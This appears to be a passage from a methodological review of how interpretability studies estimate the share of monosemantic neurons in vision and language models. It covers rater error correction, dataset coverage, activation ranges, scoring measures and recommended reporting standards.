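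In OpenCLIP, the share of Rosetta Neurons that GPT-5.4 judged monosemantic rose as the models got larger, while the share among the other neurons fell. A study that sampled only one of these groups would get the wrong trend for the other. Rosetta Neurons also make up a smaller share of larger networks, because their number grows roughly in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share falls by about 60%.

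Two neurons in a language model can appear to have the same meaning but differ greatly in how accurately they identify it. Dravid and colleagues used a Rosetta Neuron in Pythia to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in several programming languages, with an F1 score of 0.98. Another neuron that fired on JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 from choosing at random. These are two hand-picked neurons, so they can't show how common either kind is.

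### Correcting for rater error

Raters can miss a real concept or see one that isn't there. Sensitivity is the share of truly interpretable neurons that a rater marks as interpretable, and specificity is the share of the others that the rater correctly rejects. The observed share is then

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

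true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies it to an observed share of 35%. The last column also accounts for the sampling error from rating only 60 neurons.

| Kind of rater | Sensitivity | Specificity | True share | 95% interval with 60 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often misses a concept | 0.70 | 0.90 | 42% | 22% to 62% |
| Often sees a false pattern | 0.90 | 0.75 | 15% | 0% to 34% |

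Rater error can raise or lower the observed share, and correcting for it widens the interval even if we know the error rates exactly. It could also explain why Anthropic's raters reached different figures, about 20% and 40%, for the share of ordinary neurons that are interpretable. If the true share were 35%, a rater with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.95 would report 21%, and one with 0.9 and 0.87 would report 40%.

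Nobody has measured these error rates for the ratings in the first table. The check that Dravid and colleagues ran on GPT-5.4 implies a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of about 0.89 for identifying which new images activate a neuron. GPT-5.4 could be more or less accurate at classifying neurons as monosemantic.

To measure how often such verdicts are wrong, we need neurons whose correct label we already know. The control questions in the SemanticLens user study came close to this, but their pass mark of 72% is fairly low for estimating what share of neurons are interpretable. A rater with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.72 would mark 28% of neurons as interpretable even if none of them were.

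The correction also assumes that raters agree on what counts as one concept. A rater who counts cats and dogs as one concept isn't making a mistake if the instructions allow it. Raters may therefore disagree because they use different definitions, and adjusting for error rates can't correct for that.

### Missing concepts and hidden ones

The dataset can make the share of interpretable neurons look too low if it has no label for a neuron's concept, or too high if none of its inputs contain a neuron's second concept.

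These errors can partly cancel. Suppose that 350 of 1,000 neurons are monosemantic, but the labels lack a concept for 140 of them. Another 195 neurons are polysemantic, but only one of each neuron's concepts appears in the inputs. The study would count 210 + 195 = 405 neurons as monosemantic, or 41%. This is close to the true 35%, even though almost half of the 405 are wrong. Two studies that find similar shares could therefore both be using poor datasets.

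Missing concepts seem to be a serious problem for Broden, the labelled dataset that Network Dissection uses. In their study of crowd ratings, Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP to score several kinds of explanation for neurons in a late layer of ResNet-50. Network Dissection's labels had an average correlation of 0.12 with the neurons' activations. Joining several Broden concepts into a formula raised this only to 0.14, whereas a single concept from a method that doesn't depend on Broden reached 0.24. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that Broden lacks concepts such as animal species, which late neurons in ImageNet models need. The better method also fitted its explanations to the whole activation range, so missing concepts may not explain the entire difference. They also think Broden might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained to recognise scenes.

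Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, changed the dataset while keeping the neurons and the formula the same. They ran Network Dissection on a scene classifier once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), which are both parts of Broden. In the layer they studied, 123 neurons passed the 0.04 rule on both datasets. About half of these got very different labels (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). Neuron 239, for instance, was a pool table detector on ADE20k and a horse detector on Pascal.

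Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether these neurons might be polysemantic. They found that only 7 of the 69 passed the 0.04 rule for both of their labels, and concluded that polysemanticity was not the explanation. That conclusion seems too quick, because a neuron can't reach an IoU of 0.04 with a concept that covers very few pixels, however well it detects the concept. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. A neuron that responded to both dogs and pool tables might therefore fail the test for dogs on ADE20k.

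They recommend using a dataset similar to the one the network was trained on. To check similarity, they retrained the classifier's last layer on each dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions for 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, which suggests that ADE20k is the better choice but still differs a lot from the training data.

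Neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had labelled "possibly monosemantic", may show the opposite problem, a hidden concept. The method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 excerpts of web text from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. For this neuron, the descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

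These may be separate concepts, but the method always produces five clusters, even for a monosemantic neuron. The researchers tested the descriptions for some GPT-2 XL neurons by comparing activations on texts that fitted a description with activations on other texts. The best of a neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, but the average over all five was only 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Some descriptions may therefore name things that the neuron barely responds to. The method also used different texts from OpenAI's and included weaker activations, and either change could have revealed the extra concepts.

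The activation range examined probably has a large effect on the share of neurons judged polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues repeated Mu and Andreas's manual inspection on 128 random neurons, but with formulas for five parts of the activation range. They judged about 85% of the neurons polysemantic, compared with 31% at the highest activations. Only about 15% responded to related concepts across the whole range.

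Checking five parts of the range also gives a neuron five chances to fail. If each part independently had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, the share of neurons with unrelated concepts somewhere would be

1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%

The close match may be a coincidence, since the parts of a neuron's range aren't independent and the formulas for each part were shorter than Mu and Andreas's. But the calculation shows that the figure could rise a lot even if the lower activations were no messier than the highest ones. They may well be messier, since La Rosa and colleagues found that many parts of the range were "unspecialized", meaning that the neuron didn't respond to anything specific there, and that such parts were less common at higher activations. Some of the 85% may therefore come from weak activity that has little meaning.

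### What the score can detect

Even with perfect raters and data, the formula for scoring an explanation can hide a second concept. Oikarinen and colleagues tested scoring measures with missing labels and with extra labels. A measure passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly.

| Measure | Study that used it or something similar | Real neurons whose score fell with missing labels | With extra labels |
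|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation on all inputs | Oikarinen and Weng | 99% | 99.9% |
| IoU | Bau and colleagues; Mu and Andreas | 94% | 99.8% |
| Correlation on half strongest, half random inputs | Bills and colleagues | 88% | 60% |
| Rank correlation on half strongest, half random inputs | Bricken and colleagues; Templeton and colleagues | 80% | 60% |
| How often the concept picks out the more activating of two inputs | Zimmermann and colleagues | 95% | 59% |
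| Share of the strongest inputs that contain the concept | Bau and colleagues' check of their labels | 99% | 0% |

Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1 score, and the area under the precision–recall curve. But when simulated neurons were active on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except the share of the strongest inputs could detect extra labels.

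Either kind of failure can make the interpretable share too high, because the measure may count a neuron that fires for both cats and cars as interpretable under the label "cat" or "things in a street".

Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient. To pass, a score has to fall by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so passing doesn't show where to put the cut-off. IoU, for example, passes both tests. But if a neuron's mask exactly covered 24 unrelated concepts of equal area, its IoU with each would be 1/24, or about 0.042, and the 0.04 rule would count the neuron as a detector for one of them.

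They also tested the measures on neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's output layer, by checking whether correct explanations scored higher than wrong ones. Correlation scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. It scored 0.66 when they calculated it on a set of inputs where half were those that activated the neuron most strongly and half were random. The choice of inputs alone made it much harder to recognise a correct explanation. Output neurons are unusually simple, so the scores might be different for hidden ones.

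### Measured and inferred differences

The strongest evidence for any of these causes comes from studies that changed one thing and kept the rest the same.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result | Measured within one study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic: mean-activity index or precision | Neurons, images and a cut-off of 0.9 | 66% or 0.6% (Gale and colleagues) | Yes |
| Neurons: with or without a matching transcoder feature | Layer, rater and texts | 46% or 18% (Ye and colleagues) | Yes |
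| Number of images shown | Judge and question | Share falls, then levels off (Dravid and colleagues) | Yes |
| Rater | Models and instructions, but perhaps not neurons | About 20% or 40% (Elhage and colleagues) | Partly |
| Labelled dataset | Neurons, formula and cut-off | Different labels for about half (Ramaswamy and colleagues) | Yes for labels, no for the share |
| People or a formula | Network design and training pictures | 76% or 39% (Bau and colleagues; MIT CSAIL) | No |
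| Activation range | Number of neurons and definition of polysemantic | 31% or about 85% (Mu and Andreas; La Rosa and colleagues) | No |
| Any pattern or one rule for 80% | Very little | 100% or about 35% (Geva and colleagues; Elhage and colleagues) | No |

The effect of the statistic is the best established, because Gale and colleagues calculated both figures for the same neurons. The effect of the dataset is less certain. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that a new dataset changes what a neuron appears to detect, but the number of neurons that pass could stay the same even if every label changed.

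The gap between 100% and 35% is the hardest to break down, because the cut-off, models, texts and raters all changed at once.

### What a comparable estimate must report

Two studies could meaningfully compare their shares if both reported the following:

- **All four outcomes.** The study should count neurons with one concept, several unrelated concepts, no concept found and no activity separately. It should also state how broad a concept may be, with a ruling on awkward cases such as cats and dogs.
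- **Coverage for each neuron.** If researchers publish how much of a neuron's activity its main concept explains, readers can apply any cut-off they like.
- **The sample and its interval.** This includes the layers and any rule for leaving neurons out. For a share near 35%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 350 neurons. With a rater whose sensitivity is 0.7 and specificity 0.9, it requires about 970, even if those error rates are known exactly.
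- **Rater error.** At least two people should rate each neuron independently, and they should also rate some neurons with known answers, mixed in without their knowledge.
- **The inputs.** The study should name the dataset, say how it differs from the training data, and give results for each part of the activation range. Repeating the ratings on a second dataset would show how much the share depends on the first.
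- **The effect on the model.** None of the shares in the first table includes the intervention test in Barez and colleagues' definition. Researchers could save effort by running it only on neurons that raters call polysemantic, to find out how many of the second meanings the model actually uses.
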